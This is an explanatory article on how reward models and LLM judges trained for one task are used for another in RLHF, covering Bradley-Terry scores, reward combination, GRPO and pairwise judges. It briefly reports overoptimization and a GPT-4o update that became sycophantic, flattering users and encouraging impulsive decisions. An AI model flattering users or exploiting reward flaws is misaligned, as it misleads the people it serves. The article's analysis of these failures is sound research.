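# Learned critics trained for one task and used for another in AI alignment pipelines

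## What learned critics are and how their training can differ from their use

A learned critic is a machine-learning model trained to judge the outputs of another model, called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model and its actions are the words of a reply. Developers use critics because human judgment is slow and costly, and because qualities such as helpfulness or tact are hard to write down as a rule. People label a limited set of examples, the critic learns to reproduce the labels, and it can then score far more outputs than anyone could read.

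The most common critic is the reward model, which is usually trained on human preferences and gives a whole response a single score. A verifier estimates whether an answer is correct, a process reward model scores each step of a solution, and a safety classifier flags harmful text. A value function predicts the final reward a given policy will get by completing an unfinished response. Judges are language models that evaluate one or more answers in words. Opinions differ on how judges compare with models that only output a number. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that generative critics, which include judges, handle unfamiliar data better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that generative critics tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on benchmarks for critics.

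### The standard pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made critics a standard part of language-model training. OpenAI described the procedure for its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and later used much the same method for ChatGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by paid labelers. It then had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, using about 33,000 prompts. It used these rankings to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter language model whose last layer had been replaced with one that outputs a single number. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

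The step from rankings to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It takes the chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, for the same prompt $x$, to be the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

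$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is small when the critic scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one higher. For example, the loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

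A developer who has such a critic can use it without touching the policy. In best-of-n, the policy writes $n$ responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y_i)$$

This only filters the policy's output. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, also fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses. Lambert reports that successful implementations use 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

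The other main use is to train the policy on the scores directly. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the copy's. The objective rewards high scores and penalizes this divergence, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

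### Queries, and how they come to differ

A query is one use of a critic, consisting of an input and the question someone uses the critic's score to answer. Four properties describe most queries. The input may be a whole response or only a prefix, the first part of an unfinished one. The score may stand for a rank, a grade or a probability. The inputs come from some distribution, such as one model's ordinary samples. Finally, someone may only read the score, or may put pressure on it by selecting the highest-scoring outputs or training the policy to raise it.

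A train-use mismatch is a difference in any of these properties between the queries a critic is trained on and those it receives in use. The standard pipeline has several such mismatches.

| Property of the query | While the reward model trains | While the policy trains on its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the input | A finished response | A finished response |
| Meaning of the score | Order among responses to one prompt | Amount of reward for this response |
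| Distribution of inputs | Responses mostly from earlier, supervised models | Responses from the current policy, which changes with each update |
| Pressure on the score | None | Training drives the score up |

Only the form of the input stays the same between the InstructGPT reward model's training and its use. The pipeline still works, since labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. A mismatch between training and use can therefore cause failures but doesn't always, and measuring how much harm it does takes experiments.

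Optimization pressure is a separate item in the list because it can cause harm even when the policy has not changed. In best-of-n sampling, every candidate is an ordinary sample from an unchanged model. But each score combines the true reward (the quality developers want the critic to measure) with some error, so picking the highest score tends to pick a response whose error raised its score. Researchers call it overoptimization when optimization goes so far that the score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

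The designers of the early pipelines knew about the shift in distribution. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) says one reason for the KL penalty is to keep the policy near the range where the reward is valid. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives almost the same reason, that the penalty guards against outputs too different from the reward model's training examples. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) says the penalty "ensures" the samples stay in-distribution for the critic. That is too strong, because a penalty discourages drift but sets no limit on it.

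Developers can retrain the critic as the policy changes instead of restricting the policy. In the 2019 work, the team periodically retrained the reward model on new samples when it collected human labels during training. The InstructGPT team described collecting comparisons on its current best policy to train a new reward model, although most of its comparisons came from the supervised models.

It has never been entirely clear whether continued human feedback or a KL term matters more. A LessWrong discussion, *on learning to summarize*, quotes a warning from the original 2017 paper on RLHF: "Training the reward predictor offline can lead to bizarre behavior". The paper concluded that people must keep giving feedback while the policy learns. A reply in the discussion offers another explanation for the bizarre behavior, that the 2017 setup had no KL term.

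The format of a critic's output also doesn't show which queries suit it. Lambert compares a value function with an outcome reward model, which is a kind of verifier. Both can have the same architecture and produce one number after every token (the word pieces a language model writes in), so an engineer could swap one for the other without getting an error message. The outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labeled solutions to estimate the probability that the answer will turn out correct, whereas the value function estimates the reward still to come under the current policy. Its training targets therefore change whenever the policy does.

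### Objective mismatch in earlier work

Concern about this sort of gap comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and then uses the model to plan. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers optimize one objective, prediction accuracy, in the hope that another, success at the task, will also improve.

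"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" tested how closely a dynamics model's predictive accuracy tracks the reward an agent earns by planning with it. The experiments used 1,000 models for cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. Accuracy on data covering the whole range of states showed no clear relation to reward. A further experiment took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. It searched for settings that lowered the reward, with a heavy penalty for any loss of predictive accuracy. Reward fell to 98 while accuracy improved slightly. This was a deliberate attack, so it gives little evidence of how often such models arise by accident, but it proves that predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee good planning.

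Lambert and colleagues also tried to fix the mismatch by weighting the training loss so that errors near an expert's path through the task counted most. This focused training more on the states that matter for planning, and it improved the agents' performance when datasets were small. But the method needs a good path in advance, and finding one is usually the goal. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) instead trained the model and policy on one shared objective, designed so that improving either one raises a lower bound on the expected reward. By 2023, there were enough proposed solutions that Wei, Lambert and colleagues organized them into a taxonomy in their survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

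Lambert and Calandra applied the idea to RLHF in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023). They describe three parts that developers optimize or measure separately: the reward model, the policy and the evaluations of the finished system. Developers train the reward model to agree with a fixed set of preferences, then assume that its score will reflect how good the policy is. They consider this case harder than the original one, because a model-based agent has a true reward from its environment to check against. They credit direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with linking two of these parts, but the choice of preference data and evaluations remains a problem. In *Lecture 8* (2026), Lambert called the RLHF version the same mismatch "one level up" and described reward-model accuracy as a proxy for a proxy.

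Objective mismatch is broader than train-use mismatch because it includes the choice of evaluations for the whole system, whereas a train-use mismatch concerns one critic and its queries. The similar-sounding "training-inference mismatch" in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a numerical discrepancy in the policy. The software that generates text and the software that computes updates assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters.

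### Telling a mismatch from an ordinary error

A critic may fail in use because it was never very accurate, even on the task it was trained for. The InstructGPT team split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Much of the error probably reflects disagreement among people, since the labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. More data or a larger model might have reduced the error somewhat, but bringing training closer to use could not have, because in this test the models were used for the same task they were trained on, predicting labelers' preferences.

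A useful way to test whether the mismatch causes a failure is to compare the critic with a matched one, trained on the kind of query it will receive and otherwise kept as similar as possible. If the matched critic reduces the failure, the mismatch was at least part of the cause. If the failure persists at the same size, limited capacity, too little data or faulty labels are likelier explanations. In many cases, the matched critic will remove only part of the failure, and the rest will be due to ordinary error.

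Keeping all else equal is difficult. A matched critic is often trained on fresh data, which might help regardless of the kind of query it contains. Sometimes the matched labels are worse, for instance when people find it harder to grade one answer consistently than to choose between two. If the matched critic then does no better, its labels may be the reason, and the mismatch may still be real.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model at intervals to suit the current policy. Each time, it also starts measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy, which effectively loosens the penalty, so any improvement could have come from that change alone. To check this, one control kept the original reward model and changed only the penalty, and another reset the value function and optimizer but left the reward unchanged.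 Tuning the penalty's strength for the ordinary method raised its score from a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment, but the method with the retrained critic still scored higher. This is fairly good evidence that the outdated critic was part of the problem.

A reward signal can err even when its use matches its intended purpose. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for "Nerdy", a personality that users could select in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score outputs with the creature words above outputs for the same problem without them. OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy setting, for which it was designed. The habit then spread to other settings because the model generalized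 from its training, and probably also because its outputs entered later fine-tuning data. Optimization pressure from training on the score certainly amplified the error, but the main fault was the signal's bias within its intended setting. A new critic built for that setting with the same bias would have repeated the error. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

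## Preference scores used as absolute grades

Reward models trained on pairs are trained to predict which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer. Developers often use the score for other decisions, such as whether an answer is good enough to show a user or keep in a training set. Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine what score is high enough for that, and training on more pairs of the same kind wouldn't either.

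### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Suppose someone takes a trained reward model $r$ and adds to each score a number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$. The two answers in a training pair share a prompt, so the added number cancels:

$$\big[r(x,y_c)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_r)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

Adding the same number to a reward model's scores for all answers to a prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry loss on any pair, even if the number is different for each prompt. Preference data therefore determine the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, but not the overall level of those scores.

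For example, prompts A and B each have two answers, and a developer accepts any answer that scores above 0.

| | Better answer | Worse answer | Chance of preferring the better one | Threshold at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4.1 | 3.1 | 73% | Accepts both |
| Prompt B | -0.5 | -1.5 | 73% | Rejects both |
| Prompt A, with 5 subtracted | -0.9 | -1.9 | 73% | Rejects both |

The first and last rows fit the preference data equally well but lead to opposite decisions. Both answers to prompt A may be excellent, or both may be poor answers to a prompt that happens to get high scores.

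A trained network produces some level for every prompt, and that level may carry information because the network applies what it learned from other prompts. But no training pair corrects the level when it is wrong. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that their best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from -33.50 to 2.654 on the answers in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They advise interpreting such a score only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

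### Which uses depend on the zero point

The prompt-dependent offset $c(x)$ doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, because adding the same number to every candidate's score leaves the same candidate on top. It also doesn't affect reinforcement-learning methods that sample several answers to a prompt and subtract their average score from each, because the average contains $c(x)$ too and the subtraction removes it.

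Training on raw scores is a less obvious case, since the policy then receives the score as an amount of reward. With the usual KL penalty, however, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Adding $c(x)$ multiplies the numerator and denominator of the optimal policy by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the policy doesn't change. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that a prompt-only term changes neither the preference model nor this optimal policy. Large offsets can still make individual training updates noisier, which is one reason to subtract the average.

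Prompt offsets can distort both score thresholds and filtering across prompts. Suppose a developer scores one answer to each of 100,000 prompts and keeps the top tenth. Prompts with high offsets will be overrepresented, and the filter may discard a very good answer because its prompt has a low offset. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore recommend Bradley-Terry models only for relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten answers to each prompt.

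### Adding up several reward models

Developers who want answers to be both helpful and harmless often train one reward model for each property and add the scores. The models' offsets, $c_1(x)$ and $c_2(x)$, don't affect how a plain sum compares answers to the same prompt, because $c_1(x)+c_2(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The problem with adding scores is the size of the gaps between the scores each model gives to different answers.

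The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores is the log-odds that people prefer one answer to the other. It measures how predictable the preference is, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. If 99% of labelers prefer one answer for its tone and 73% prefer the other for its safety, the gaps are 4.6 points and 1 point, so adding the tone and safety scores favors the answer with the better tone.

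Gaps also depend on how the developer built the preference data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied datasets in which the chosen answer is the best of $n$ samples. In the simplest version, where the rejected answer is a separate random sample, Bradley-Terry training recovers

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best-of-}n}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

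The fraction compares how often best-of-n and ordinary sampling produce the answer. The formula ranks answers to a prompt correctly and again contains an unknown $c(x)$. When each individual answer is rare, the scores of two answers differ by about $(n-1)\ln(F_1/F_2)$, where $F$ is the share of ordinary samples that an answer beats. An answer at the 90th percentile then scores 0.6 points higher than the median answer if $n$ is 2, and 8.8 points higher if $n$ is 16. If scores from two models are added, a harmlessness model trained on best-of-16 data could outweigh a helpfulness model trained on best-of-2 data, even if both rank answers perfectly.

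Another problem, described by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, is that a raw sum lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. They compare two answers with a reference answer that counts as good enough. The first beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, which gives it 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4 points. The second beats it 99% of the time on one property but only 45% on the other, which gives it 4.6 - 0.2 = 4.4 points. The totals are equal, although only the first answer is reliably good on both properties.

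Their remedy is to choose a reference answer $y^{\text{ref}}$ for each prompt and transform the score before adding:

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The transformed score is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. If people judge the properties independently, the sum of these scores is the log-probability that the answer is good on every property. With the KL penalty's strength set to 1, the ratio of the balanced answer's probability to the lopsided one's is about 1.8 times as high with the transformed sum as with the raw sum. The transformation also shrinks the differences between very high scores. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01.

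The team tested this with 220-million-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and a small PaLM 2 model as the policy. In both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the sum of transformed scores produced more answers that beat the starting model's median on both properties than the best weighted sum of raw scores did. The team judged the answers with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some errors with the small ones. In the single-property experiments, the transformation also did better when a separate PaLM 2 model judged the answers.

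An ablation in the same work gives direct evidence that the zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid left performance unchanged, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score, which makes 0 the "good enough" threshold for every prompt, gave worse results than using raw scores. That threshold is too low for some prompts, so the reward flattens out while the answers are still poor, and too high for others, where the transformation has almost no effect.

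The reference does not always turn the score into an absolute grade, though. For harmlessness, the team used variations of "I can't answer that," which is a sensible minimum. For helpfulness, the team had no such answer, so in the single-property experiments it used the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's samples, which is a low bar if all those samples are bad.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually,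 but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. User feedback can also favor agreeable answers, which OpenAI says probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and does not name the scale of the scores as a cause. It says that the relative weighting of its signals shapes the final behavior, but does not explain how it combines them. The account is equally consistent with a sum in which user approval outweighed a penalty for flattery and with a thumbs-up signal that was itself biased toward flattery, which rescaling would not fix. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, though some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy.

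### Dividing by the group's spread

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement-learning method, does more to the scores than remove the offset. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for a prompt and computes an advantage for each, a number that tells the training update how strongly to encourage or discourage that output:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

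GRPO's subtraction of the mean is harmless because only the differences between preference scores have meaning, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of those differences. A group with scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 has a standard deviation of about 0.007 and advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and -1.41. A group with scores of 5, 0, 0 and -5 has a standard deviation of about 3.5 and the same advantages, so GRPO pushes the policy equally hard in both cases. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, however, people would prefer the best output to the worst about 50.5% of the time in the first group and almost always in the second.

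Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, argue that this damages image generators. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt, using reward models that score one image at a time. With a reward model called HPSv2, the score kept rising even as the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. The researchers attribute both failures to an "illusory advantage": the reward models give similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by that small spread inflates trivial differences, including any small bias in the reward model. HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and its images deteriorated sooner.

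The damage was easier to see in the images than in the usual metrics. The model trained on HPSv2 scored slightly above the original FLUX.1-dev on all four automatic measures of image quality, but it fell from 61.30 to 58.77 on UniGenBench, the team's own benchmark of how well images follow their prompts.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A critic compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. To separate the effect of using win rates from the effect of changing the critic, the team also ran a control that kept UnifiedReward as the critic and only converted its scores to win rates. GenEval, in the last column, is an independent test of whether images match their prompts.

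| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a critic that compares two images | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The control substantially reduced the drift toward dark images, so the way the team used the scores was part of the problem. But changing that accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gained on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 points came with the new critic, which may simply be better at scoring images.

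The small standard deviation probably does not explain the drift either. Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, and without ties, eight images always have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7, up to 1. Eight nearly identical images therefore receive the same set of advantages as eight very different ones, as could also happen with raw scores. A more likely explanation is that win rates put a tighter cap on an outlier's advantage. With raw scores, one image that scores far above seven equal ones has an advantage of about 2.6. With win rates, the top image gets about 1.5 however far ahead it is, so exaggerating whatever the critic scores highly is rewarded less. A run that subtracted the mean but skipped the division would help separate these explanations.

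Win rates are practical to compute in this setting. With eight images per prompt, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with sixteen it took 22 seconds instead of 5. Win rates also tolerated some error, since randomly flipping 10% of the comparisons lowered the UniGenBench result only to 67.92.

### Giving zero a meaning

Win rates and reference answers work around the missing zero point. Developers can also collect data that establish a zero point, or at least reduce the number of unknown offsets.

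One way to make scores comparable across prompts is to have labelers compare answers to different prompts. When a labeler compares an answer to prompt A with an answer to prompt B, the offsets $c(A)$ and $c(B)$ no longer cancel, so the data constrain their difference. If enough of these comparisons link the prompts, only one unknown constant remains for the whole model. A developer could then set one threshold by checking a modest number of answers by hand.

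Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tested cross-prompt comparisons as a way to get more reliable labels. Two answers that a model gives to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes them hard to label reliably. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so a labeler is more likely to order them correctly. Across more than 12,000 runs with six language models, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs were better at picking the best of 500 answers than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was largest when the answers to each prompt were alike and shrank when they differed a lot.

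This is good evidence that cross-prompt pairs can improve ranking, but best-of-500 doesn't depend on the zero point, so it doesn't test whether thresholds became more reliable. The labels also came from existing "gold" reward models instead of people. If those models were trained on same-prompt pairs, their cross-prompt labels would include arbitrary offsets. People might struggle to label such pairs too, since it isn't obvious how to compare a good recipe with a mediocre proof.

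Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier. They labeled each answer as a winner or a loser, trained the classifier on single answers, and used its log-odds of winning as the reward. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models in best-of-500 sampling, particularly with noisy labels, but did worse when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The classifier's score does have a definite zero, at even odds of winning. But when answers are paired with others to the same prompt, half of them win even if all are terrible, so a positive score only means that an answer is better than usual for its prompt.

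Ratings measure absolute quality more directly than preferences do. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated the helpfulness of two answers to each prompt from 0 to 4 and then chose between them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used the same prompts and answers to train one critic to predict the ratings and another on the preferences. The rating model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained on the preferences from the same starting point scored 92.7. Training on ratings therefore sacrificed little or no ranking accuracy. It also gave the scores a stable meaning, with 3 standing for "mostly helpful" and 4 for "perfectly helpful," so a developer who filters a whole dataset at 3 knows roughly what the cutoff means.

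RewardBench tests only whether a critic orders two answers correctly, so it can't measure that second advantage. (The Ties test in its successor, RewardBench 2, also measures the gaps between scores.) The team got its highest result, 94.1, by training the rating model further with a Bradley-Terry loss and then extrapolating the change in its parameters. The resulting model, the same one whose scores ran from -33.50 to 2.654, was better at ranking but no longer used its original scale.

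Ratings are coarse. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Raters may also be stricter on some prompts than on others. To analyze this, Lee and colleagues model each observed reward as the sum of a part the critic can learn, a part that depends only on the prompt, and random noise. They compare a critic that predicts ratings with one that predicts differences between ratings for the same prompt.

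Taking the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt removes the part that depends only on the prompt, along with the errors that arise when the critic can't represent that part. This gives the pairwise method a better guarantee when the critic is chosen from a finite set of candidate functions. For linear critics, neither method is always better. If the answers to each prompt have similar features, their differences contain little information, and the pairwise estimate becomes noisy. This bias-variance tradeoff may help explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether pairwise losses help.

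The theory measures success by the reward lost when a system picks the answer with the highest predicted score for each prompt, so it treats information that depends only on the prompt as a nuisance. A developer deciding whether to accept or reject an answer may need exactly this information, because it can include whether every answer to the prompt is bad. A pairwise loss discards it even when the ratings contain it.

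Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, keep the comparison format and let the labeler reject every answer. They give this "outside option" a score of exactly 0, so that the chance of choosing answer $i$ from $J$ answers is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for rejection, since $e^0=1$. The score is now the log-odds of choosing the answer over rejecting everything, and a positive score means that a typical labeler would find the answer acceptable. In the earlier example, the scores for prompt A now imply about a 1% chance that a labeler rejects both answers, and those for prompt B imply a 55% chance. Subtracting 5 from prompt A's scores would raise its figure to 64% without changing the odds between the two answers, so data on rejections now makes it possible to distinguish the shifted scores from the originals.

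Rho and Lee use such a critic to keep best-of-n from returning an answer when every candidate is bad. Their system generates candidates in small batches, stops as soon as one clears the threshold, and can decline to answer if none does. In experiments on the sentiment of movie reviews, ordinary best-of-n returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers with 32 candidates as with one. The new method cut these failures by 70% when tuned for reliability, and ran more than 22% faster on average when tuned for speed. Sentiment is easy to define, so the gains may be smaller for open-ended requests.

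The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators had a similar option, "Neither response is valid," but the team excluded those labels before training. Keeping them requires some care because the zero point depends on how often rejections appear in the data. If labelers reject every response in 10% of cases and a developer resamples the data so that these cases make up 50%, Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias implies that every score drops by 2.2 points. An answer that labelers would choose over rejection at odds of 8 to 1 would then score below zero.

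## Language-model judges trained on pairs and asked to grade single answers

A language-model judge trained on pairs reads two answers together, writes out its reasoning and names the better one. A reward model trained on pairs instead gives each answer its own number, even if the zero point is arbitrary. Policy training usually needs a reward for every response, so developers who use a judge have to convert its choices into numbers or train it differently.

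### Scores and written verdicts

A Bradley-Terry reward model reads each answer separately, so it can score one on its own, whereas a pairwise judge reads both answers before it writes anything. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. The judge receives a prompt and two answers, writes its reasoning and ends with a verdict, A or B. Reinforcement learning then gives the whole text a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. This reward doesn't measure how good either answer is by itself, since it can be 1 whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

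The reward is also a weak check on the judge's reasoning. With only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that training then reinforces even a poor critique that preceded a correct guess. They counted how often a correct verdict came with a critique that largely missed a human critic's core arguments. Adding a training reward for covering the right points cut that share from 25.8% to 17.1%. This matters for single grades because a grade depends on the judge's assessment of one answer, which verdict-only training checks only indirectly.

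### Turning verdicts into numbers

Developers can have the same judge grade each answer on its own, compare every answer with one reference answer, or compare answers with each other in a tournament. The costs below assume one call per grade or comparison.

| Conversion | Calls for n answers | Calls for 8 answers | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grades | n | 8 | Ties and noise |
| Fixed reference | n | 8 | Results depend on the reference |
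| Knockout tournament | n - 1 | 7 | Results depend on the draw |
| All pairs | n(n - 1)/2 | 28 | Cost, and circular verdicts |

The simplest way to convert a pairwise judge is to ask it for a grade. This is also the clearest mismatch between training and use, because training never rewarded the judge for grading. Even without pairwise training, grades are often too coarse to separate similar answers. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe grades bunching between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1 as a policy improves. For an example query, regrading the same answer changed its grade about as much as switching to another answer did. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that even a judge trained to grade single answers gave both answers in a pair the same grade 8.2% of the time. Averaging eight grades per answer reduced this to 0.47%. It also raised average accuracy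 on four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, so it did more than break ties at random, but it takes eight times as many calls.

Comparing each answer with a fixed reference keeps the judge on the pairwise task it was trained for. The reference is hard to choose, because nearly every answer beats a weak one and loses to a very strong one. The judge also never directly compares two answers that both beat the reference.

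In any comparison, the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. The usual remedy, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), is to run both orders and combine the results, which doubles the number of calls. A critic that outputs scores instead of text can avoid the problem with less computation. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, built an image critic for simulated driving videos that computes a score for each order, $s_{12}$ and $s_{21}$, and sets the probability that image 1 is better to $\sigma((s_{12}-s_{21})/2)$. Swapping the images only changes the sign of the input to $\sigma$, so the two verdicts always agree. The most computationally demanding part of the network processes each image only once, whereas a judge that writes out its reasoning has to write it again for the second order.

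Judging each pair in both orders doesn't prevent circular preferences. Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No three scores can reproduce these verdicts, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If the judge compares all pairs, each answer wins one of its two comparisons and gets a reward of 0.5. Because the rewards are equal, GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

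A knockout tournament between three answers produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the draw. The judge compares two answers first, then compares the winner with the third. First, second and third place earn scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| First match | Final | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B beats C | A beats B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
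| C beats A | B beats C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Whichever answer sits out the first match wins the tournament. After GRPO's normalization, C's advantage is 1.22 under the first draw and -1.22 under the second, so the same verdicts can push the policy toward C or away from it. Repeating the tournament with new draws averages this out, and over all three draws each answer averages 0.5. A fixed reference doesn't help either, because with A as the reference, C ranks above B even though the judge picked B over C.

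### Tournament ranks as rewards

ArenaRL keeps the pairwise form throughout policy training. Its policy, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, plans trips and writes research reports using tools. The judge compares two complete attempts, including the reasoning and tool calls, in both orders. In a simple knockout, two strong attempts may meet in the first round. To prevent this, the system first compares every attempt with the one the policy writes when it always picks the most probable token. The results seed a knockout, which pairs the strongest with the weakest. An attempt's place, counted from 0 for the winner, then becomes its reward:

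$$r_i = 1-\frac{\text{rank}_i}{n-1}$$

The team tested several formats with eight attempts per prompt. On its travel-planning benchmark, the policy beat a fixed set of baseline answers 16.4% of the time before reinforcement learning. Training on reference comparisons alone raised this to 27.8%, the seeded knockout to 32.5% and all pairs to 32.9%. The seeded knockout nearly matched all pairs with 14 comparisons instead of 28. Both counts double when the judge sees each pair in both orders.

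In the main travel-planning comparison, ArenaRL scored 41.8% and GRPO with single grades scored 16.4%. Both used the same judge models, but the judge's input in the single-grade version included only the final answers. Some of the gain may come from also giving the judge the reasoning and tool calls. Ranks also have the same weakness as win rates, because they discard how far apart the attempts are.

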